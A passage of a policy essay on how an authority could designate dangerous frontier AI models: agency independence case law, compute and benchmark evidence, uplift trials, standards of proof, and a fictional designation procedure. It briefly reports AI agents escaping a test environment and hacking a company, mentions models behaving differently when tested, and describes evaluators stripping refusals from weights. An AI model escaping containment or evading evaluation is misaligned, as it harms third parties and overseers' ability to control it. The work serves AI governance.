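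A multi-member body would make retaliation harder because several officials would have to agree. The drawback is delay, as with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose ordinary procedure takes months. Congress has traditionally made such bodies independent by allowing the President to dismiss their members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but has since narrowed the protection.

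In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect a single director from dismissal if that director ran an agency with substantial executive power. It applied the same rule to the head of the housing finance regulator in 2021. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two members of multi-member labour and employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, though it treated the Federal Reserve as different because of its unique structure. That December, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed Federal Trade Commission member, it heard argument on whether to overrule the 1935 decision that allowed such protection for commission members. Congress would be unwise to make an AI authority's fairness depend on protecting its members from dismissal.

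The Court has also limited how independent a technical body can be inside a department. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it held that patent judges appointed by a cabinet secretary could not issue final decisions that no superior could review. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the appointment of a health task force whose recommendations bind insurers, partly because the health secretary could review them and dismiss the members at will. A CAISI director appointed by the Secretary could make the first finding about a model, but the Secretary would need the power to overrule it.

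Congress could still make interference visible by requiring CAISI to put its finding in the administrative record and the Secretary to give reasons for rejecting it. It could also require a court order before a ban, as Anthropic's draft did. Federal judges have life tenure, so the President could not dismiss the person who made the final decision.

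## What can be proved about a model's danger

A cabinet secretary, a technical institute and a judge would all have to work from the same few kinds of evidence: how much computation went into a model, how it scored on tests, how much it helped people in experiments, what has gone wrong in use, and how many people use it. Most of this evidence describes what a model can do or how widely it is used, so a provider can accept the figures and still deny that they prove the model is dangerous.

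### Training compute

Training compute under California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The developer holds the records, so outsiders currently mostly have to guess the amount. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition, it must favour tests that outsiders can verify.

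Their guesses can be badly wrong. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶, based partly on the profit Anthropic seemed to make from running them. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov accepted that some Opus models had probably stayed below 10²⁶. If an authority had designated one of those models based on his earlier estimate, it could have lost a legal challenge as soon as Anthropic produced its logs.

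Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall below the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above it, and Nesov thought the disclosure did not rule out that its largest models had used more compute.

Recent experiments suggest roughly how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the computation needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the American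 threshold, so the rate for large models could be quite different.

Better auditing would solve only the measurement problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job. They argue that robust audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. That figure concerns how a company divides its computing power among activities, not the size of one training run. If the same error applied to a training run's total computing power, it would matter only for models very close to the threshold.

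A provider would do better to challenge the inference from computation to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of capability than a count of operations, but Kaplan objected that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

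### Benchmarks and the conditions of the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones in its July guidance. Evaluators use open-ended tests when they cannot easily define a single right answer. The benchmark's owner usually holds the questions and the provider holds the model, so an authority needs both to cooperate if it wants to repeat a result.

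The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 per cent with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score. If a regulation had set the threshold at 80 per cent, Astra would have met it only with the adapted setup.

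Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. The standard setup is better for comparing models, which matters under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, while the adapted setup better shows what a determined user could get out of the model, which matters more for misuse. An authority has to choose a setup before it sees the results and explain its choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, asks evaluators in published guidance to keep both the settings and the scoring comparable, and to try repeatedly to draw out a model's full ability.

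Scores are also hard to interpret as amounts of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which one extra point always means the same improvement, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent may be a smaller advance than a rise from 90 to 95. If an official wrote that a model was "twice as capable" because its score had doubled, the provider could easily challenge that claim on appeal.

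Many benchmarks have no error bars either. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models.

Benchmark evidence can become outdated during the proceedings. Frontier models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. Eight months later, one had reached 100 per cent, and the test could no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures.

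Fast progress can also make it unclear which model a finding is about. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026 about a threshold in the company's safety policy, which is met when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. Both statements can be true, but only the first is evidence about whether Mythos 5.2 should be designated.

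### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also test models for specific skills in areas such as hacking and virology, because a high score for general reasoning does not show that a model can help with an attack. These tests give more direct evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they can be flawed too.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that one widely used test of customer-service agents counted empty answers as successes. It estimated that such flaws could make an agent's performance look up to 100 per cent better or worse in relative terms. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, which measures whether an agent can exploit real security holes in web applications, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 per cent. A provider could find such faults if it had access to the test's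 code, but otherwise it could dispute only the score.

A sound test may still measure only part of what an attacker needs. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1 per cent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. These scores are strong evidence that o3 could answer hard questions about laboratory work, but the test did not involve anyone carrying out that work.

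Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements for evaluations that would address most of these complaints. A result should be internally valid, meaning the test measures what it is supposed to under its own conditions, and externally valid, meaning the result holds outside the test. Other evaluators should be able to reproduce it, and the method should work on other models. External validity is the hardest to show for a dangerous skill, since nobody can ethically carry out the attack. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

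Access limits what outsiders can check. They can usually query a model through its programming interface but cannot inspect its weights or internal activity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The Commission's July 2026 regulation (EUR-Lex) lets it demand more access and specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. These details affect the result because an evaluator with a slow connection and a deadline makes fewer attempts and may miss what the model can do.

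### Comparing people with and without the model

The most direct evidence of misuse potential comes from experiments on people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift". Two trials published in 2026 made similar comparisons and got very different results.

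Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks involved in making a virus from genetic material. In the model group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual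 tasks. The researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

A provider would quote the completion rates, and an authority would quote the upper end of that interval. The completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial neither proved a serious effect nor ruled one out. The gap between the two studies suggests that answering questions well is a poor substitute for laboratory skill, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Later models may give much better practical help, and people with laboratory training might benefit more than the novices did.

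Trials large enough to settle such disputes would be expensive. If a model raised novices' success rate from 10 to 15 per cent, a trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional significance level. An authority could seldom run a trial of that size before the developer replaced the model, so it would usually have to base its decision on smaller studies, whose results both sides could cite in their favour.

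### Incidents

An incident is evidence of what a model did outside the test. The developer has logs of it, and a victim may have its own. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which established without a benchmark that they could attack a real company.

It is harder to say what such an event proves in law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the episode below SB 53's reporting threshold. A provider can also argue that it has since fixed the fault, that the model involved was an unreleased version, or that the model's usual safeguards were off. These may be good answers to a designation of the current model, as Kadi's were to sixteen-year-old allegations.

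The absence of incidents proves much less than providers may claim. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that estimating probability only from past frequency gives a harm that has never happened a probability of zero. A company could then lower its measured risk by collecting less data, one form of what they call "risk hacking". A better method is the standard statistical rule that if no harm occurs in *n* independent uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A million uses without harm are therefore compatible with a rate of three harmful uses per million, or 3,000 in a billion.

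The parties also have to agree on what they are counting. Suppose each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a disaster. A provider could truthfully call that negligible, but in a year with a billion conversations, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions, which would make it harder for either side to pick the one that suits it.

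### Reach

Reach, one of the criteria in Annex XIII, is the number of people or businesses that use a model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers has the figures. Once it publishes the weights, nobody has complete figures, because one download may serve thousands of users and another none. A provider could dispute the count, much as Zalando disputed its own user count, but the count is easier to prove than almost anything else about a model.

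Some harms get worse as more people use a model, such as the harm from a fault that makes it give bad medical advice. The number of users matters little to the risk of a biological attack, because one user is enough to carry it out. An authority that relied on the number of users would therefore need to explain which harm it had in mind.

### Who is qualified to test a model

A court will give a test result little weight if the evaluator was incompetent or had a stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues identify a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models. But company staff know the model best, and governments may lack people with the skills and information to replace them.

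The EU is working out what to require of outside evaluators whom providers hire. In June 2026, the AI Office asked for experts with experience of studies such as uplift trials, attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of a model's internal workings (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It presented a draft scoring system to 19 organisations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, be skilled at testing, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked the AI Office to clarify how it would score independence.

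That scoring system will not apply to experts whom the Commission appoints itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), these experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. California has passed a law to certify independent AI auditors, but de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the full registry is not due until 1 January 2029.

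Few people have both subject knowledge and skill at testing models. A virologist can tell whether a model's protocol would work but may not know how to get the best protocol out of the model, while an AI engineer has the opposite problem. A finding that a model poses a biological danger needs both skills. It also needs someone who can report uncertainty, which the UK AI Security Institute calls critical, and who had no part in proposing the designation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. That access would improve their evidence, but evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation may hesitate to displease it.

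### What a test that is 90 per cent accurate proves

Even an accurate test can produce many false designations if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 4 of 40 models are dangerous, and a test classifies both kinds correctly 90 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models and 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 harmless ones, so a flagged model is as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

A second test with the same accuracy can help if its errors are independent of those of the first.

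| Rule for flagging a model | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Two tests, both positive | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Two tests, at least one positive | 3.96 | 6.84 | 0.04 |

If the authority requires two positive results, 90 per cent of the models it flags will be dangerous, but it will miss 19 per cent of the dangerous ones instead of 10 per cent. If it accepts either result, it will miss almost none of the dangerous models but flag nearly seven harmless ones.

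Real tests are rarely independent. Two virology tests may draw on the same published protocols, so a model that has memorised them will look dangerous on both. Two evaluators may use the same weak prompting method and miss the same ability. Suppose that whenever one test is wrong about a model, the other is wrong half the time. Two positives would then flag 3.4 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so only about 65 per cent of those flagged would be dangerous. An authority gains more from combining different kinds of evidence, such as a question test and a laboratory trial, than from repeating similar tests.

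The 90 per cent figure is generous, because nobody has enough models known to be dangerous to measure a test's error rate. A provider would be entitled to ask where any such figure came from.

### Choosing a standard of proof

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence an authority must reach before it acts. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the standard divides the risk of error between the two sides. The right division depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false designation and *M* the cost of a missed one. Designating the model has an expected cost of error of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it alone has one of *pM*. Designation is the better choice when

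*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed designation and a false one are equally harmful, the authority should designate a model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the authority should designate when the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. In the example of the 40 models, all three rules in the table do equally well at that ratio. One positive result out of two should be enough if a miss is more than nine times as harmful, but the authority should require both if it is less.

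Whether a model should be designated depends partly on the consequences of designation. Suppose that failing to designate a dangerous model would lead to an expected €10 billion of harm that designation would have prevented. If a false designation means a €10 million audit, the authority should designate a model when the probability that it is dangerous is just under 0.1 per cent or higher. If it means a ban that costs €5 billion, the probability should be above one third. In the example, a single positive test would justify the ban, but not if a second test came back negative. The audit would be worthwhile for all 40 models, even those with two negative results.

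The danger of a low standard of proof is that an official can justify acting on almost any evidence by assuming a large enough catastrophe, since the harm from a missed designation is mostly guesswork. The starting proportion of dangerous models matters just as much. If it were one in a hundred instead of one in ten, a model that tested positive once would have only an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is far too low to justify the ban.

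Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as taking a "severity-first" approach to the uses of AI it restricts, in which regulators judge how bad a harm would be before they consider how likely it is. This suits catastrophic risks better than multiplying severity by probability, because the product can look small when the probability is tiny and poorly known. It also saves regulators from estimating probabilities for minor harms. But almost any general-purpose model can feature in a severe scenario, so a severe outcome should be a reason to investigate a model, and regulators should still need evidence about the model itself.

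The legislature should set the standard of proof by statute, before anyone knows which models it will apply to. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency deciding a case after a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act must normally find the facts more likely than not to be true. A U.S. agency that wanted to act on a 10 per cent probability would therefore be legally safer with express permission from Congress. Congress could instead change what the agency must prove, for instance that a model gives novices substantial help with a listed weapon, rather than that an attack will follow.

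EU law gives authorities more freedom to act through the precautionary principle, which allows preventive measures while the science is uncertain. In *Alpharma v Council* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the court now called the General Court held that the EU could act before a risk was fully proved, but not on a purely hypothetical one. A laboratory trial with a wide margin of error might meet that standard, but a scenario that nobody had tried to check against the model probably would not.

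## A designation procedure that could survive challenge, step by step

If a legislature has set the standard of proof by statute and created an authority to apply it, that authority could designate a dangerous model in about two months and still give the provider a fair chance to answer. In the US, Congress would have to grant this power explicitly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts no longer let an agency claim authority over a major economic or political question based on a vague statute, and concludes that no existing agency has general authority to block the release of a model.

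In a fictional example of how the dates could work, a company called Harrow plans to offer its model Wren 4 on its own servers and then publish the weights in June 2028. The statute in this example covers any model that gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a listed biological weapon. Before the authority restricts a model, it must find it more likely than not that the model gives such help.

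| Date | Step | Does US law require it? | Does EU law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The authority publishes criteria and test methods | Not usually | Only if the statute calls for general rules |
| 1 March | A trigger opens the case | No | No |
| 15 March | Notice with a draft statement of reasons | Yes | Yes |
| 17 March | Restricted disclosure | Unclassified evidence, yes; closed evidence, case by case | Access to the file, yes; access for outside technical experts, no |
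| 7 April | The provider answers and submits its own tests | Yes | Yes |
| 21 April | Independent re-testing ends | No | No |
| 28 April | The provider comments on the new results | Yes, if the authority relies on them | Yes, if the authority relies on them |
| 12 May | Reasoned decision | Yes | Yes |
| 19 May | Publication | Final orders, usually | The model's name, yes; the reasons, no |
| 25 July | A court rules | Review, yes; a deadline and technical help, no | Review, yes; a deadline and technical help, no |
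| 11 May 2029 | The designation expires unless renewed | No | No |

A step marked "no" in both columns only makes the decision more accurate. Most of the others also protect it in court.

### Criteria, trigger and notice

The authority publishes its test on 10 January. Volunteers without training in biology spend three days planning how to make a harmless stand-in virus. Half of them use the model and half use only the internet, and virologists then judge which plans would work. The model's help counts as substantial if it raises the share of workable plans by at least ten percentage points. The authority keeps the exact tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

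Publishing the method first is wise even where the law does not require it. Under the MetLife ruling, a US authority that departs from its published method must explain the change. The EU ruling on platform fees annulled decisions because their method should have been set out in a general rule. Free speech is another reason. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but they advise legislators to plan as if it might. If it does protect them, a system of advance approval would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government.

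On 1 March Harrow tells the authority about the planned release and sends its own test results, which are high enough to justify a closer look. An incident or an outside researcher's report could also open a case. The authority writes down its reasons for opening the case, as the EU's scientific panel must do for an alert under Article 90 of the AI Act. Reasonable suspicion is enough to open a case, because the only consequence for Harrow at this stage is a test.

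The statute has to let the authority test a model it has not designated. The AI Act gives clear permission for this only after an alert. As a precedent, the U.S. Code (2011) lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council ask the Federal Reserve to examine a company solely to decide whether to designate it. If the test finds no grounds for designation, the authority closes the case and publishes a short explanation, so that outsiders can spot a missed designation. A dated record of the case also helps the authority rebut a claim of retaliation.

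In this case, 15 of the 60 volunteers who used Wren 4 produce workable plans, compared with 6 of the 60 who did not. On 15 March the authority sends Harrow a draft statement of reasons. The draft identifies the version tested, links each piece of evidence to part of the statutory definition, and proposes to ban both the hosted service and the publication of the weights. It also lists changes that would avoid a designation.

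The D.C. Circuit has required this kind of notice since its 2001 terrorism ruling and applied the rule to a technology company in *Hesai*. Article 41 of the EU Charter has the same effect.

### Disclosure, the provider's answer and re-testing

Two days later, outside lawyers and technical experts Harrow has named can read the unclassified file, including the test code and the volunteers' plans. The European Commission's 2026 rules on fines are a good model. They allow the Commission to show sensitive documents only at its own premises, and require the outside experts to report any job they take with the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation. For classified evidence, the authority writes a summary and, where possible, lets a cleared expert read the original, as the Ninth Circuit suggested in *Al Haramain*.

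Harrow has 21 days to answer, counted from when its experts can open the file rather than when the notice arrives. The EU also sets a 21-day minimum for fines, although its draft rules had allowed as few as 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Two weeks would barely give a provider time to recruit volunteers, repeat a three-day trial and have experts grade the plans.

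On 7 April Harrow objects that the virologists could recognise plans written with Wren 4 by their style, which may have influenced the grading. It also points out that the authority tested the model without the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions on Harrow's servers, and submits its own trial with the filter on.

Evaluators who took no part in the first test check both points. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal published in June 2026, suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund. Both ideas would stop Harrow from choosing a lenient evaluator, and the authority from choosing one who would confirm its first result.

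The evaluators rewrite all the plans in one style and have different virologists grade them. This time 13 of the plans written with Wren 4 are workable, down from 15, and the other group still has 6. With the filter on, only 7 of 60 new volunteers succeed. But the weights would reach the public without the filter, and when the evaluators work directly with the weights, they need two days to remove the model's trained refusals.

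Harrow receives these results on 21 April and has a week to comment, because under *Hesai* and the 2010 terrorism ruling, an authority cannot rely on unclassified material it has not shown the other side. Harrow can also ask for a short oral hearing, which *Londoner* supports. The two sides' experts may settle a technical point faster by talking than by exchanging more letters.

One option in Anthropic's framework would limit the agency much more by barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make retaliation harder, but a dangerous model would go undesignated if the developer and its evaluator both missed the danger. Letting the agency order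 a second test by evaluators it cannot choose would close this gap and keep much of the protection against retaliation.

### What the decision has to contain

The authority decides on 12 May, 58 days after the notice. The Council needed 105 days for the same stage in MetLife's case.

| Part of the decision | What it would contain for Wren 4 |
|---|---|
| The harm and how it would come about | An untrained person downloads the weights, removes the refusals and obtains a workable plan for a listed virus. That person must still get materials and do the laboratory work. |
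| The evidence and its uncertainty | Wren 4 raised the share of workable plans by about 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1 to 25). The trial tested planning, not laboratory skill. |
| Likelihood and severity | The model probably meets the ten-point test. An attack could kill thousands of people. Its probability is unknown, but free access to the weights would increase it and controls on the sale of materials would reduce it. |
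| The provider's objections | The grading was partly biased, and the authority has corrected it. The filter works on Harrow's servers but would not protect published weights. |
| The cost | Harrow expects to lose €40 million of business if it cannot publish the weights. |
| Why lesser measures fall short | The evaluators removed the refusals in two days. A licence forbidding misuse would not stop a criminal, and after a trial release nobody could recall the copies. |

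The decision forbids Harrow from publishing the weights and requires it to keep the filter on, but allows the hosted service. The draft would have banned the hosted service too, so the procedure prevented an unnecessary ban.

Harrow will object that the confidence interval includes zero. The result might be considered statistically insignificant in a scientific journal, but the standard in the statute is only "more likely than not". For someone who starts with no view either way, the figures imply about a 60 per cent chance that the true effect is ten points or more, which is enough to restrict the weights. With the filter on, the same calculation gives about 7 per cent, far too low to ban the hosted service.

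The authority should weigh the restriction's cost because the MetLife judge faulted the Council for ignoring cost, and EU law requires measures to be proportionate. If a successful attack would cost €10 billion and the restriction would prevent it, the restriction is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 0.4 per cent. The authority should state these assumptions, since Harrow may have good reasons to dispute them. It should also explain why lesser measures fail. The California judge found nothing on that issue in the Pentagon's record about Anthropic.

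Harrow then has a week to ask the authority to remove confidential passages before publication. The public version names the model, describes the dangerous ability in general terms and gives the main results, but leaves out the tasks and the plans.

### Review by a court

The statute allows 30 days to sue, as Dodd-Frank does. Harrow sues on 26 May, and the court has 60 days to rule. The restrictions stay in force until then unless the judge suspends them. A neutral technical adviser can explain the trial to the judge but, in the US, cannot add to the administrative record. EU judges can also commission an expert report. The AI Act sets no deadline for their ruling, so a provider there would have to ask for the General Court's expedited procedure.

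The judge should be able to cancel the decision or send it back with a 30-day limit, after which the designation lapses. Dodd-Frank doesn't allow the second option, and the People's Mojahedin's 600-day wait showed the danger of a remand without a deadline. With both options and a deadline, Harrow would have a ruling by 25 July, 132 days after the notice, compared with the 573 days MetLife waited.

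### Expiry and renewal

The designation lasts twelve months. A shorter period would suit the speed of AI development better, but the authority might then replace each decision before a court had ruled on it, as happened with EU sanctions listings.

To renew the designation, the authority must send a new notice by 14 March 2029 and repeat the procedure with current evidence, in line with *Kadi II*. It should also ask what the restriction still achieves, because keeping Wren 4's weights private may protect nobody if other companies have published equally capable weights by then.

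Mark and Scher suggest the reverse arrangement, in which the government licenses a model and the licence lapses unless the developer renews it. This avoids giving the developer a permanent legal claim to the licence. But if the agency is slow, a safe model has to stop when its licence lapses, whereas under expiring designations the same delay frees a dangerous model from the designation's requirements. Licensing therefore makes more sense if most of the models it covers are dangerous, and expiring designations make more sense if only a few are.

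If Harrow fixes the problem, for example by retraining Wren 4 without the relevant biology data, it can ask for delisting at any time instead of waiting a year. The authority then has 30 days to answer. If it misses that deadline, Harrow can go straight to court, which OFAC's petitioners could do only after much longer delays.

### The emergency track

Suppose instead that on Monday 6 March Harrow announces that it will publish the weights on Friday. The authority has only its first test results, and the ordinary procedure would end two months too late.

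The Supreme Court has allowed governments to act before a hearing when the public is in danger. Mark and Scher cite a 1908 case about the seizure of diseased food. They contrast it with *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which required Georgia to give an uninsured driver a hearing on his possible fault for an accident before suspending his licence. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve can take emergency action against a designated financial utility, such as a clearing house, if it has "reasonable cause" to find an imminent risk of substantial harm and a majority of the Financial Stability Oversight Council agrees.

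An emergency order against an AI model should require similar agreement and a written finding of reasonable cause to believe four things:

- this model has the dangerous ability, according to a test or an incident and not just a scenario;
- the harm would be as severe as the statute requires;
- the harm could happen, or become irreversible, before the ordinary procedure ends;
- no narrower order would prevent it.

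The authority can then forbid publication for 72 hours. It must tell Harrow at once and, within a day, ask a court to extend the order. U.S. law already provides for a fast, secret hearing when the Treasury Secretary seeks to have a failing financial company taken over. The Secretary files a sealed petition, which the company can oppose in a closed hearing. If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically. For AI models, the order should instead expire unless a judge extends it.

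| Date | Emergency step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The authority forbids publication for 72 hours and tells Harrow why |
| 7 March | The authority files a sealed petition |
| 8 March | Harrow receives the draft statement of reasons, which starts the ordinary procedure |
| 9 March | A judge hears both sides and extends or ends the order |
| 16 March | The authority must have held a full hearing on whether the emergency continues |
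| 5 May | The order ends, whether or not the authority has reached a decision |

The order can last at most 60 days, which gives the authority two days to send the notice and 58 days to complete the procedure. The authority cannot renew it on the same evidence. Anthropic's framework offers a similar option, a provisional measure that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. The EU would need a new power for this, because the Commission cannot impose interim measures on a provider that has broken no rule.

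Mark and Scher leave open whether the Constitution would require compensation for money a developer has spent on a model that the government stops. A statute could settle part of this by requiring the government to cover a developer's direct losses when a court finds that an emergency order had no adequate basis.

No order can recall weights that are already public. The authority can still forbid Harrow to distribute more copies or improved versions, ask hosting sites to remove theirs, and warn laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. But it should lift any ban that no longer protects anyone. In 1979 the US government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

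Acting before publication is much easier. A general rule could require every developer above a certain size to give 21 days' notice before publishing weights. Under *Bi-Metallic*, such a rule would not require individual hearings, and the authority would rarely learn of a release only four days ahead.

### Updates, fine-tuning, tools and successors

The decision identifies Wren 4 by a digital fingerprint of its weights and also covers later versions that Harrow derives from it, so that Harrow can't end the designation with a trivial change. The Commission's guidelines take the same approach to the original provider's updates, which are "never a new model", according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

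Harrow should not have to report every update. Anthropic's framework would require a new safety document when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones in a listed area of risk, or when a developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards. The same test could determine when Harrow has to report a change to Wren 4.

Fine-tuning by other companies is harder to deal with. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. If Wren 4 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁶. The evaluators who removed the refusals might have needed only 10²¹, a hundred-thousandth of that.

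The one-third figure is only an indication. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the safeguards is a significant enough change, although its own figure would weaken that argument.

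A fine-tuned version of a designated model should stay covered as long as it can still do what led to the designation. This is a better test than one based on computation. The company that fine-tuned the model had no part in Harrow's case, so it should get a notice and ten working days to show that its version lacks the ability. A model trained from scratch on Wren 4's answers has different weights and needs its own designation.

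New tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose Harrow connects Wren 4 to software that controls laboratory robots. A recital of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists "the tools it has access to" among the grounds for a designation. Harrow would have to report the connection. The authority could then test the model with the software and amend its decision after hearing Harrow on the new connection only. Such a connection could also reopen the case of a model that the authority had cleared. The Commission's 2026 rules allow cases about fines to be reopened if a model's systemic risks change significantly.

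In October 2028 Harrow finishes training Wren 5. The authority should apply the same tests to it as to the previous model, but make a new finding. If Wren 5 reaches the ten-point level in the published trial, the authority can presume that it is dangerous and shorten the procedure. The authority might send a notice on 16 October, receive Harrow's answer on 6 November and decide on 20 November. The presumption is reasonable because new models are usually at least as capable as the ones they replace. Harrow can still rebut it, for example by showing that it left the relevant data out of the training.

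Harrow might also try to avoid the designation by transferring Wren 4 to a subsidiary under a new name. Dodd-Frank lets the Council designate a company's financial activities if the company has organised itself to evade the law, and a statute on AI models should include a similar power. The authority should not benefit from a change of version either, so if it amends the designation while Harrow's lawsuit is pending, Harrow should be able to challenge the amendment in the same case.

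### Whether two months is fast enough

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei published with Anthropic's framework in June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Mark and Scher say that in the US, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. They say the separate process for approving questions to ten or more companies can take up to 208 days, but that figure seems to leave out a final 60-day review.

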